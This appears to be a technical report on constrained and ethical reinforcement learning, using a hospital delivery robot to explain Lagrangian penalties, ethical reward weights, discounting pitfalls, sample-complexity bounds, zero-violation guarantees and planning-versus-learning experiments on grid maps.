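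Over many rounds this averages 8 steps and 0.05 intrusions per trip, as the linear program's solution does. The opening phase causes 70 intrusions in 700 trips, 35 more than the budget allows, and the robot never offsets this excess later. Averaged over 10,000 trips, however, the excess is only 0.0035 per trip. The penalty is in effect a running total of the excess, so as long as it stays bounded, the average excess per trip must approach zero as the number of trips grows.

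Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version. If some policy stays strictly within every limit, the rewards are bounded, and each round gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's performance, then the long-run averages satisfy the limits with probability 1. The reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η, so a larger η weakens the guarantee on speed, though it also shortens the opening phase.

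This holds only while the updates continue. If a hospital stops training and keeps the latest policy, the robot either always goes past the ward or never does, depending on which round was last. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows this oscillation in a problem much like the junction, with a single choice between two actions. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), by the same group, shows it in a small grid world.

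The usual proofs avoid this problem with a method that stores every policy from training and draws one at random for each use. In the hospital, this would work as well as a coin flip at the junction, provided the robot draws again for every trip. But storing the policies takes a lot of memory, and Lu and colleagues warn that any single policy drawn from the collection may violate the constraints badly. They report that practitioners deploy the final policy instead and give up the guarantee.

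Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating λ after training. During training, the robot learns what to do for every value of λ, which it treats as part of its state. The hospital's robot would then keep alternating between corridors and stay within the budget in the long run.

Another remedy is to pay the robot a small bonus for acting unpredictably, measured by the entropy of its choices. The best policy then changes gradually with the penalty. In the hospital, with a bonus of weight τ, the best probability of taking the short corridor is

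p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 0.1λ)/τ))

With τ = 1, moving λ from 38 to 42 changes p from 55% to 45%, whereas without the bonus p would drop from 100% to 0%. The bonus also makes the robot somewhat erratic at junctions where randomness serves no purpose, so τ has to be small. Lu and colleagues prove that, with this bonus and a good initial policy, the final policy comes within ε of the best reward and of the limits after a number of policy-gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε^3.5, up to logarithmic factors. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy improves it fastest. Halving ε takes about eleven times as many evaluations, and a robot without a model would have to estimate each gradient from many trips.

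The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. In the hospital, with λ = 30 and a weight of 1,000 on the squared term, the best policy takes the short corridor on 60% of trips. As λ rises to 40, that share falls smoothly to 50%. The squared term depends on the expected number of intrusions, which is a property of the whole policy, so a fixed penalty per intrusion could not have the same effect. The known guarantee for this method's final policy is weaker, with work proportional to 1/ε⁶.

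Even when all this works, the budget holds only on average. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) measured the consequences in Craftax, a survival game where breaking an ethical rule, such as one against killing harmless animals, earns a higher score. They compared agents with similar average scores and looked at the worst tenth of episodes. In those episodes, agents with fixed penalty weights averaged 2.20 violations, and agents trained by the Lagrangian method with a budget of one averaged 1.14. Agents that kept a running tally of violations, and earned almost no credit for the task once an episode had more than one, averaged 1.04.

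The gap between the last two groups is small, and each setting had only three training runs. Both groups differ much more from fixed weights, but a plot of average score against average violations did not separate the methods. A hospital that reviewed only its monthly intrusion rate could miss the same difference.

### Weights that make every optimal policy ethical

A fixed penalty works when the rule has absolute priority. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, split the ethical reward into a penalty for breaking norms and a bonus for praiseworthy acts. They call a policy ethical if it achieves the best possible total on both counts. Their theorem states that some weight w exists for which every policy that maximises

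task reward + w · ethical reward

is ethical, and is also the best at the task among ethical policies.

The proof relies on a finite MDP having a finite number of deterministic policies. Each unethical policy earns less ethical reward than an ethical policy in some state, and a large enough w makes that shortfall outweigh anything it gains on the task. The largest weight needed for any one unethical policy is enough for all of them. In the hospital, with a penalty of 1 per intrusion, the only ethical policy in this sense is to take the long corridor every time, and any w above 40 produces it. The theorem doesn't provide a way to obtain the half-and-half policy, because it doesn't allow for a tolerable number of intrusions.

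The theorem assumes that at least one ethical policy exists. This assumption can fail even in a simple building. If the hospital also gave a bonus for bringing water to the patient in the private ward, no policy could both earn the full bonus and stay out of the room.

Finding w requires more than the theorem does. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give an algorithm that takes the complete MDP, transition probabilities included, and computes the policies that are optimal for some weight. It then compares the most ethical of these with the runner-up. They demonstrate it on a small grid where garbage blocks an agent's way. The agent can throw the garbage at another agent or push it into a wastebasket, and its task is to reach its own goal quickly:

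| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Obeys the norm only | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The last threshold, w = 0.7, solves 0.59 + 2.4w = 1.43 + 1.2w. With w = 0.71, a Q-learning agent settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, reports a similar success with a conversational agent that has to ask survey questions respectfully.

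Q-learning performed the final step, but the guarantee came from a computation with a known model. A team that has the model could use it to plan directly. Without one, the team has to guess the weight w, and no guess is safe for every building. The threshold in the hospital is the number of steps saved divided by the number of intrusions added, or 4/0.1 = 40. If the long corridor also carried a risk of 0.099, the threshold would be 4/0.001 = 4,000. A huge precautionary weight makes learning harder, because a single intrusion then shifts an estimate by thousands and hides differences of a few steps.

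The weight also depends on which states it must cover. The algorithm checks the states where episodes begin. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the method to a simulated bridge, with a penalty for pushing people and a reward for rescuing them. The required weight rose to 3.56 when the agent had to behave ethically from every state. A robot that explores or gets pushed off course may well end up in states where no episode begins.

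### A discount that keeps the robot from its goal

The convergence theorem in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and the theorem about ethical weights both concern discounted rewards. Convergence therefore means finding the best policy for the discounted problem, which may be a bad policy for the real task.

Georgiev and colleagues show how bad with six states in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The robot moves one state up or down at each step, and trying to move down from 0 leaves it there. A step from state x costs x + 1, and the trip ends at state 5. Going straight from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step for ever, which is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals become

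to the goal: 1 + 0.9·2 + 0.81·3 + 0.729·4 + 0.6561·5 ≈ 11.43

staying at 0: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

The optimal policy from state 0 therefore never reaches the goal. The same holds from state 1, where stepping back and staying there costs 11 and continuing costs about 11.59. A discount factor above about 0.917 removes the problem in this example, but this threshold depends on the costs and distances. A planner using the same discount factor would have the same problem.

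An ethical penalty can cause the same problem. Suppose workmen have closed the long corridor, waiting at the pharmacy carries a penalty of 1 per step, and each intrusion carries a penalty of 100 on the fourth step of a trip. Without discounting, the expected penalty for a delivery is 6 for the steps plus 10 for intrusions, or 16 in total, which is better than waiting forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is about 4.7 + 7.3 = 12 for a delivery but only 10 for waiting forever, so the robot avoids intrusions by never leaving the pharmacy, and patients get no medicine.

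Minimising the average cost per step avoids discounting but can also produce the wrong behaviour. In the row of six states, staying at 0 averages 1 per step and going to the goal averages 3, so the robot again stays put unless it earns a bonus for arriving. If the bonus is too large, a short, high-cost route can score better than a longer, lower-cost one, because the robot collects the bonus more often. Georgiev and colleagues prefer to end the trip at the goal and count the true costs.

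### Rewards for rules about events

The discount factor matters again when the rule is a formula in LTL. A learner without a transition model can still use the automaton from the planning method, since the automaton is built from the rule alone. The program updates the automaton's state as the robot moves, and Q-learning stores an entry for each combination of position, automaton state and action. The designer must then choose rewards so that maximising them means obeying the rule.

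For the rule "never enter the ward", the robot can earn 1 − γ on every step until it breaks the rule, and nothing afterwards. If it always obeys, the discounted total is exactly 1. If it is certain to enter the ward after 100 steps, the total is 1 − γ¹⁰⁰, which is 0.63 for γ = 0.99 and 0.01 for γ = 0.9999. The true probability of obeying is zero in that case, so the total is a good measure of it only when γ is very close to 1. With γ = 0.99, the learner would rank the policy that enters after 100 steps above one that always obeys with probability 0.5 and fails at once otherwise. For a rule such as disinfecting after each visit to an isolation room, the robot earns the reward only when the automaton is in "clear", the state it must keep returning to.

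Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, place the algorithms of Bozkurt and co-workers and of Hasanbeig and co-workers in this family. Each algorithm's learned policy becomes optimal for the original rule as one or more settings, such as a discount factor, approach a limit. How close the settings must get to that limit depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

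Yang and colleagues prove that no choice of reward can remove this difficulty. They consider algorithms that, for any error ε and failure probability δ, return a policy whose probability of obeying the rule is within ε of the highest achievable, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Such an algorithm exists only if the rule is decidable within a finite horizon, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the robot has obeyed. "Stay out of the ward for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "never enter the ward" and "eventually reach the pharmacy" do not.

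A version of their argument for a robot runs as follows. The robot circles a loop for ever and can keep to the left or the right. On one side it has a probability p per lap of drifting into the ward, and on the other the same probability of drifting into a charging dock, where it stays. It doesn't know which side is which. One choice obeys the rule for certain and the other is certain to break it sooner or later, but until the robot has drifted at least once it can only guess. To be right with probability 1 − δ it needs at least

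N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

laps. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 laps if p is 0.01 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of laps is enough for every building. Under a rule covering only 100 laps the ignorance would hardly matter, because with p at one in a million even the wrong side leads into the ward just 0.01% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also ran Bozkurt's algorithm on their two-sided problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples it needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

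The limit applies to every learner that faces unknown dynamics, including one that estimates a transition model and plans with it. It holds even when the algorithm can sample any action in any state, in any order. A robot that has never drifted has no data on where the drift leads, regardless of how it stores its experience. A planner that is given a model avoids the limit only because an engineer has already specified which side is dangerous, and it fails if the engineer got that wrong.

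If the engineer knows only that no transition has a probability below 0.01, the robot on the loop can stop after 161 laps and be right at least 90% of the time. A hospital can also write its rules for one trip of limited length, since a robot can learn such rules under the theorem. Another option is to keep the relaxed reward at a fixed discount. Yang and colleagues conjecture that this reward is learnable, but the robot may then learn to enter the ward after 100 steps.

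## How many trials constrained learning needs

Suppose the engineers don't know how often the hospital's robot strays into the ward, so they test it by sending it down the short corridor. If it completes 59 trips without an intrusion, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit of 0.05, because a robot that strayed on 5% of trips would have only a 4.8% chance of such a run. At the true rate of 0.1, the robot would intrude about six times in 59 trips, and it would have a 0.2% chance of passing the test.

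After a failed test, the engineers still have to find the best mixture of corridors. The robot may take the short corridor on a share of trips equal to 0.05 divided by the chance of straying, so the engineers need a good estimate of that chance. Estimating it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 trips and causes about 350 intrusions. Estimating it to within 0.005 takes four times as many trips, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trips.

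A robot that already has a correct model can plan without any of these trips. Someone may have had to measure the robot's drift to build the model, but they could have done that while the ward was empty.

### Learning a model under a budget

A method's sample complexity is the number of trials it needs to find a policy of stated quality with stated confidence. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves bounds on it for a learned-model method. The algorithm counts which states follow each action and re-estimates the transition probabilities whenever visits to some state-action pair have doubled. It then plans with these estimates, using the Lagrangian method to handle the budget. For actions the robot has rarely tried, it assumes a higher reward and a lower cost than the data suggest, so that the robot tries them. The final policy is a random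 mixture of the policies from training.

The number of episodes, or trips, that the algorithm needs is about

S · A · H³ / ε² if the final policy may exceed the budget slightly

S · A · H⁵ / (ε² · ζ²) if it may not exceed the budget at all

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a trip. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step. The error ε is how far the policy's expected reward may fall short of the best possible. In the first case, it is also how far the policy's expected cost may exceed the budget. The feasibility margin ζ, also called the Slater constant, is how far the safest policy's expected cost falls below the budget. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

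A guarantee of no violation takes H²/ζ² times as many episodes as one that allows some violation, where H is the number of steps in a trip and ζ is the margin. With 20 steps and a margin of 2, it takes 100 times as many.

The extra factor arises because a learner must aim below the budget by some amount Δ to be sure of staying within it. It can always do this by following the safest policy on a fraction Δ/ζ of trips. In the hospital, lowering the target from 0.05 to 0.04 means replacing the half-and-half policy with the long corridor on 20% of trips, which adds 0.4 steps to the average trip. In general, a trip under the safest policy can earn up to H less reward, so aiming lower can reduce the average reward by up to HΔ/ζ. To keep that loss below ε, the learner must limit Δ to εζ/H and estimate expected costs about that precisely. Replacing ε with εζ/H in the first formula gives the second.

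Costs can't be negative, so the margin is never larger than the budget, and a strict limit always comes with a small margin. In the hospital the margin is 0.05, so with trips of 10 steps the ratio H²/ζ² is 40,000. This ratio overstates the difference between the two formulas because the first uses the same ε for speed and for intrusions. An ε of 1 would be a reasonable tolerance for lost steps but would allow an extra intrusion on every trip. If the hospital accepted an excess of 0.01 intrusions, the first formula would give 10 million episodes per state-action pair, compared with 40 million from the second formula with a loss of one step. Under a hard ban the margin is zero and the second formula gives no finite number, which makes sense because no run of clean trips can prove that a risk is exactly zero.

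For a map with 1,000 positions, five actions, episodes of 20 steps and an ε of 1, the first formula gives 40 million episodes, which would take more than a thousand years at a hundred episodes a day. This figure is for the hardest map of that size, where every action may behave differently in every position and at every step of the episode. Real floors are much the same from one metre to the next, and a robot that assumes this can learn far faster.

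Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove that no algorithm can do much better when the budget is strict. They use a discounted problem, in which 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the trip length, and show that in the worst case any algorithm needs at least on the order of

S · A / ( (1 − γ)⁵ · ε² · ζ² )

samples. The proof constructs a set of nearly identical problems. In each, one action in one state has a slightly different chance of staying put, and this decides which policies meet the limit. An algorithm that has to be right about all of them must try every action in every state many times.

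This lower bound holds even for an algorithm that can query a simulator about any state in any order. Liu, Li and Yang explain that it also holds for a robot that has to drive from place to place, because any method that let the robot learn from fewer samples could be run in the simulator too. The bound also applies to model-free methods. When small violations are acceptable, both papers find that learning under a budget takes about as many samples as learning without one.

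Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm takes the margin ζ as an input, but a hospital may not know its value for an unfamiliar building. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate ζ to within a factor of two with extra queries to the simulator.

Learning may take even longer when a robot must follow several rules at once. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, give an algorithm whose sample bound grows with the number of rules, d, if small violations are acceptable, and with d³ if they are not. Going from one rule to ten would then multiply the bound by 10 or by 1,000, though these upper bounds may overstate the samples needed. When small violations are acceptable, they cite an earlier algorithm whose bound grows only with the logarithm of d, but also with the square of the number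 of states.

### Regret with and without a model

Results on model-free learning usually concern regret, the total reward a robot loses while learning compared with following the best permitted policy from the start. A regret bound can be converted into a number of trials. Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm has a regret of about √(SAH³K) after K episodes, so it loses about √(SAH³/K) per episode on average. Setting this average equal to ε gives their first formula.

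Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced Triple-Q, which needs neither a transition model nor a simulator. It keeps one table of action values for the reward and another for the constraint. A running total of past violations, called a virtual queue, determines how much weight the constraint gets, much as the adjustable penalty does in the Lagrangian method. Wei and colleagues prove that the regret is at most on the order of

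(1/ζ) · H⁴ · √(SA) · K^(4/5)

Triple-Q's average regret per episode falls as K^(−1/5), where K is the number of episodes, so halving it takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many episodes. The learned-model methods it is compared with have a total regret bound that grows as K^(1/2). Under that bound, average regret falls as K^(−1/2), so halving it takes 4 times as many episodes. Cutting the average to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many episodes with Triple-Q and 100 times as many under the K^(1/2) bound.

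Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that model-free learning is slower. Triple-Q might do better than its proven bound, or another model-free algorithm might. Wei and colleagues left open whether the K^(4/5) bound could be improved, and later work has improved it.

*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (Zhou, Wei and Ying, 2023) uses the fact that a robot with a single budget needs to randomise in at most one state. Its algorithm, PRI, first uses many short runs of Triple-Q to find which actions it can drop without losing reward or breaking the limit. In the hospital, this would leave two choices at the junction and one everywhere else. PRI then alternates among the few remaining deterministic policies and adjusts how often it uses each one until it finds the best mixture. Finally, it counts how often this mixture takes each action and converts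 the counts into a single policy, so it doesn't have to store every policy from training.

PRI's regret is on the order of H√K, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general. In a grid-world test of more than ten million episodes, PRI's regret was about a nineteenth of Triple-Q's. The proof covers only "well-separated" problems, in which dropping an action that the best policy needs always lowers the reward by a fixed amount or breaks the limit by a fixed amount. It also requires a large K, and how large depends on the size of the map.

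Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, do not need that separation. Over K episodes, their model-free algorithm keeps both regret and total violation on the order of √K, even if rewards and costs change arbitrarily between episodes. The transition probabilities, rewards and costs must be linear functions of known features of each state and action. The best earlier algorithm for a similar setting had a bound of K^(3/4), which means that halving the average regret takes 16 times as many episodes. An ordinary small map is a special case with one feature for each state-action pair, so regret there no longer has to grow faster with K for model-free learning than for model-based planning. However, the learner must see the complete reward and cost functions after each episode, not just the values along its own path. Yu and colleagues say that a few modifications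 would remove this requirement for costs that follow a fixed distribution.

Their bound doesn't depend on the feasibility margin. This is consistent with the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, which applies to learners whose final policy must not exceed the budget at all. A learner whose total violation grows as √K may not meet that requirement, because its average excess per trip shrinks towards zero but may never reach it.

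*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work suggesting that model-free and model-based methods need almost the same number of samples on small maps without constraints. Vaswani and colleagues note that both can reach the best possible rate with a simulator. Model-free methods need less memory. For 1,000 positions and five actions, a table of action values has 5,000 entries for each step of the trip, while a full transition model has 5 million.

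### Where a model provably saves trials

There are proofs of a gap between model-based and model-free methods on larger problems. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019) studies a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic. A typical case is a robot correcting small deviations from a planned path.

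One task is to predict the long-run cost of a given controller. The model-based method fits the linear function to the recorded states and calculates the cost from it. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, fits the values directly to the observed costs. On a family of examples with n state variables, the squared error after T steps is at most on the order of n²/T with a model and at least on the order of n³/T without one, so a robot with 12 state variables would need about 12 times as much data without a model. This is probably because the model-based method learns from all n variables of the next state at each step, while the model-free method learns from only one new cost.

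When the task is to improve the controller, the gap grows to several factors of the number of state variables and control inputs, at least on the simple examples that Tu and Recht analyse. Their results apply as the amount of data becomes very large, and they compare particular algorithms, so another model-free method might do better.

Sun and colleagues rule out a class of such methods for factored MDPs, whose states consist of several variables that each depend on only a few others. Robots among people often face something similar, since where a pedestrian goes next depends on what is nearby and hardly at all on people far away. A learner that knows which variables affect which can estimate a few small tables instead of one huge one.

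For some problems with trips of H steps, a model-based algorithm provably needs a number of trips that grows only polynomially with H, while every model-free algorithm needs on the order of 2^H, or about a billion trips when H = 30. With far fewer trips, a model-free algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance, on at least one of these problems, of returning a policy that loses half the maximum reward.

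The number of trials each learner needs depends heavily on what information it starts with. Sun and colleagues call an algorithm model-free if it can access a state only through the values that a set of candidate functions assigns to it. This restriction has no effect on a small map, but it can hide information the algorithm needs when states are complex. The model-based algorithm is given a set of candidate models that includes the true one, which is a stronger assumption than the model-free algorithms rely on. A richer set of candidate functions can remove the gap between the two.

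The number of trials needed may depend on something other than whether a method is model-free or model-based. *Efficiency Separation Between RL Methods* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2023) proves a similar exponential lower bound that covers Q-learning, policy gradients and several model-based methods, including tree search. A different kind of learner solves the paper's problems in polynomial time. It makes random trips, picks a rewarding end state it has seen, and learns which actions lead to which end states. In these problems, learning how to reach a chosen goal reduced the number of trials, but planning with a forward model was not enough.

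None of these three papers includes an ethical constraint. The hard cases are still hard for constrained learners, because adding a constraint that never restricts the learner doesn't change the problem. No one has proved whether a constraint that does restrict the learner widens or narrows the gap.

### What "zero violation" promises

Several of these algorithms guarantee zero violation, but the phrase has different meanings. Vaswani and colleagues apply it only to the final policy. Their algorithm first samples every action in every state equally often, including any that lead into the ward. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot trained this way would disturb patients even though the guarantee for its final policy still held.

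Wei and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues use "zero violation" to mean that each episode's expected cost minus the budget, summed over training, is no greater than zero. A trip that stays under budget can therefore offset one that exceeds it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) points out that such a guarantee doesn't ensure safety at every step. Liu, Li and Yang's guarantee allows the same offsetting. Their final policy is a mixture of all the policies from training, so its expected cost equals the average over training.

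A stricter measure, often called hard violation, counts only the trips whose policy exceeds the budget and ignores the others. For 1,000 trips in the hospital, the two measures give:

| Robot's behaviour | Expected intrusions | Excess on balance | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin at the junction on every trip | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Short corridor for 500 trips, then long for 500 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
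| Always takes the short corridor | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Always takes the long corridor | 0 | −50 | 0 |

The robot that switches halfway has zero net violation, but all its intrusions affect patients who were there during the first 500 trips. This is roughly the pattern to expect from a learner that makes its mistakes early and becomes cautious later.

A second algorithm by Yu and colleagues keeps hard violation on the order of √K. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, limit the expected cost of each action and add up every excess, so a safe step can't offset an unsafe one within the same trip. This total also grows as √K in the worst case, but only as a power of log K if every forbidden action exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount. Neither algorithm needs to know a safe policy beforehand, and both allow violations while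 the robot explores.

Even a guarantee of zero violation on balance can require an impractical number of trips. Triple-Q aims below the budget by an amount that shrinks as K^(−1/5), where K is the number of trips, and the proof needs this amount to be at most half the feasibility margin. On a map with ten positions, two actions and trips of ten steps, the proof would need more than 10⁵⁰ trips for a margin of 0.05. The algorithm can do far better in practice. In the grid-world test by Zhou and colleagues, Triple-Q ended well within its limit on balance.

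### Staying within the limit on every trip

Some learners can meet the budget on every trip, including the first, but only if they start with a policy already known to be safe. Suppose one of two corridors passes a ward, and the robot would stray into the ward on 20% of trips through that corridor but doesn't know which corridor it is. On its first trip, the robot takes the left corridor with probability p, so the expected number of intrusions is 0.2p if the ward is on the left and 0.2(1 − p) if it is on the right. At least one of these is always 0.1 or more, twice the budget, so any choice of p exceeds the budget in at least one of the two layouts. At the original risk of 0.1, a coin flip would just meet the budget, but a robot that didn't know the risk couldn't rely on this.

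*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that starts with a known safe policy and, with high probability, meets the limit with every policy it uses during training. The algorithm estimates a transition model and assumes higher costs than the data suggest. It follows the safe policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the budget. In the hospital, the robot would keep to the long corridor until its pessimistic estimate for that corridor fell below 0.025 intrusions per trip. After that, the algorithm chooses the policy that might earn the most reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

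The feasibility margin determines how fast such a learner can experiment. At first the robot knows nothing about the short corridor and must allow for an intrusion on every trip through it, so it can use the corridor on at most 5% of trips. After about 2,000 trips, it has used the corridor 100 times and caused about ten intrusions, while the budget would have allowed 100. It can then be 95% confident that the chance of straying is below about 0.16, and can raise the share to about 30%. If the safe policy itself caused 0.04 intrusions per trip, the robot could start with only about 1% of trips, and the same experiment would take nearly five times as long. The regret bound of Liu, Zhou and colleagues likewise grows in proportion to 1/ζ as the margin shrinks.

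If no safe policy is known, but the designers know that one exists and how often it would intrude, a second algorithm in the same paper keeps the net total excess below a fixed number, however long training lasts. For the map with ten positions and a margin of 0.05, that number is about 80 billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A robot that can intrude at most once per trip would never get near that total, so the bound gives little practical assurance.

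Even the guarantee for every trip limits only the expected number of intrusions. It therefore allows the ten intrusions in the first 2,000 trips, which affect ten patients. Under a hard ban, the robot could never try a corridor that might lead into the ward.

A safe starting policy is sometimes easy to find. A delivery robot can wait at the pharmacy without intruding on anyone, though a car in moving traffic can't simply stop. For a more useful starting policy, such as taking the long corridor, someone has to know before the first trip that the corridor doesn't pass a ward, and that knowledge is already part of a transition model.

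## Planning and learning compared on small maps

The bounds on learning time are for the hardest map of a given size, and most maps are easier. Researchers can compare planning and learning on ordinary maps by simulating a floor divided into squares. If the floor is small, a program can compute the best policy and its values exactly, then check every learned value against them.

Georgiev and colleagues compared planning and learning on sixteen grid maps. The robot can move to any of the four neighbouring squares that isn't blocked by an obstacle, and every step costs the same. Costs are undiscounted, so discounting can't keep the robot from its goal.

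The comparison checked whether each method found the robot a path to the goal, whether the value of the starting square was optimal, so that the route from there was the best one, and whether the values of all squares were optimal. The last check matters if someone pushes the robot off its route or sends it out from a different room.

### Maps where every move works

In the first experiments, the robot's moves always have their intended effect. Because there is no noise to average out, Georgiev and colleagues set the learning rate to 1, which makes each update replace the old value entirely. They prove that Q-learning then reaches the exact optimal values in a finite number of steps, as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every square. They ran each method 100 times per map. A Q-learning run lasted up to 1,000 trips of at most 3,000 steps, and the robot returned to the start without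 penalty after each trip.

The rival method has the robot try every action in every square. One try of each is enough when the outcomes aren't random. The program then runs Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outward from the goal and settles each square once, in order of distance. Georgiev and colleagues call this "model-free Dijkstra" because the robot starts without a map. But the robot builds a map before it plans, so this is a learned-model method in this report's terms.

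On a map chosen as representative, exploring first and then running Dijkstra's algorithm was about 135 times faster than greedy Q-learning and used about 23 times fewer actions. The greedy learner always takes the action that currently looks best. It still explores, because actions it has tried come to look worse than actions it hasn't. It found the best route from the start, but it didn't find the optimal values of all squares in any of the 100 runs. The factor of 135 somewhat overstates the difference, because the starting square's value was already correct about halfway through the run. Measured to that point, planning was about 70 times faster.

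The fastest Q-learning setting that always found every optimal value made 90% of its moves at random. Against that setting, exploring first was 250 times faster and used 46.5 times fewer actions. Timings for other maps give smaller gaps:

| Map | Random moves in the fastest reliable Q-learning | Times more actions than exploring first | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no obstacles) | 100% | 25 | 137 |
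| 1 | 90% | 23 | 127 |
| 3 | 50% | 42 | 196 |
| 8 (very small) | 100% | 14 | 57 |
| 10 (representative) | 90% | 46.5 | 250 |

The best share of random moves differs from map to map, and a bad choice can slow learning or make it fail. On map 0, a learner that made 75% of its moves at random never found all the optimal values. On map 3, moving entirely at random took seven times as long as the best setting. An engineer with an unfamiliar building would have to find the right share by trial and error, which takes more trips.

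Much of the factor of 250 comes from Dijkstra's algorithm rather than from having a map. When the program explored first and then used value iteration, it was only about 12 times faster than Q-learning on map 10. The remaining factor of 20 comes from using Dijkstra's algorithm instead of value iteration, and the program can't use it this way when moves have random outcomes.

For a physical robot, the number of moves matters more than computing time. On map 1, Q-learning made about 93,000 moves, which would take 26 hours at one step per second. Exploring first would take at most 67 minutes at the same speed, and probably less, because the action counts for this method seem to include look-ups in the finished map. The count is about 4,000 with Dijkstra's algorithm and 35,000 with value iteration, even though the exploration is the same and only the computation differs.

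The experiments don't include methods that plan while still exploring, such as the Dyna family, which Sutton presented in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. Such a method might well fall between model-free learning and model-based planning.

### Maps where moves sometimes fail

Georgiev and colleagues then made the moves unreliable. With a fixed probability the robot makes the chosen move, and otherwise it makes one of the other available moves or stays where it is. The planner, value iteration, was given the exact probabilities, so its timings don't include learning a model. Q-learning had up to 3,000 trips.

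When 99.9% of moves worked, the run times were:

| Method | Map 1 | Map 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, faster version | 0.13 s | 0.22 s |
| Q-learning, 90% random moves, until all values were optimal | 0.28 s | 0.66 s |
| Q-learning, all moves random, until all values were optimal | 0.41 s | 2.26 s |
| Greedy Q-learning, until the starting value was optimal | 0.09 s | 0.23 s |

In Georgiev and colleagues' timings, the best reliable Q-learning setting was two to three times slower than the planner, and even purely random movement was only about ten times slower on map 10. These results don't support their claim that planning methods converge "about two orders of magnitude more quickly" here. Roughly hundredfold gaps do occur when 99% of moves work and the learner moves at random, but those runs never found all the optimal values, so their length mainly reflects the limit on the number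 of trips.

The noise narrowed the gap by slowing planning. On map 1, Q-learning took 0.28 seconds with or without the noise. Value iteration slowed from 0.016 seconds (including exploration) to 0.13 seconds because it had to average over every possible result of each move.

A planner that first had to learn the probabilities would need far more data than on the noiseless maps. If a move fails once in a thousand tries, the robot has to repeat it about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

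Greedy Q-learning got the value of the starting square right in every run at 99.9%, but one of its trips on map 10 took 27,731 steps. Its shortest trip there took 64 steps, and the planner's longest took 66. The likely reason is that a failed move put the robot on a square it had hardly visited, where its values were wrong, and it wandered. The robot is also most likely to break an ethical rule in this situation, and an average over normal trips could easily miss the violation.

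At 99%, Q-learning no longer found all the optimal values on either map, whatever the setting. Raising the number of trips to 5,000 or 10,000 didn't help. With purely random movement, the average error stayed nearly constant, which suggests that the estimates had settled around the wrong values. The hospital's delivery robot is less predictable than that, at about 1.7% per step in the short corridor.

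The learning rate explains much of this. Most of the fast runs used a fixed rate of 0.99, but the convergence theorem requires a rate that shrinks over time. Lowering the rate improved the learned value of the starting square, even when the rate stayed fixed. At 99%, a greedy learner with a rate of 0.5 got that value right in every run on both maps. With a rate of 0.99, it got the value right in 86% of runs on map 1 and 1% on map 10.

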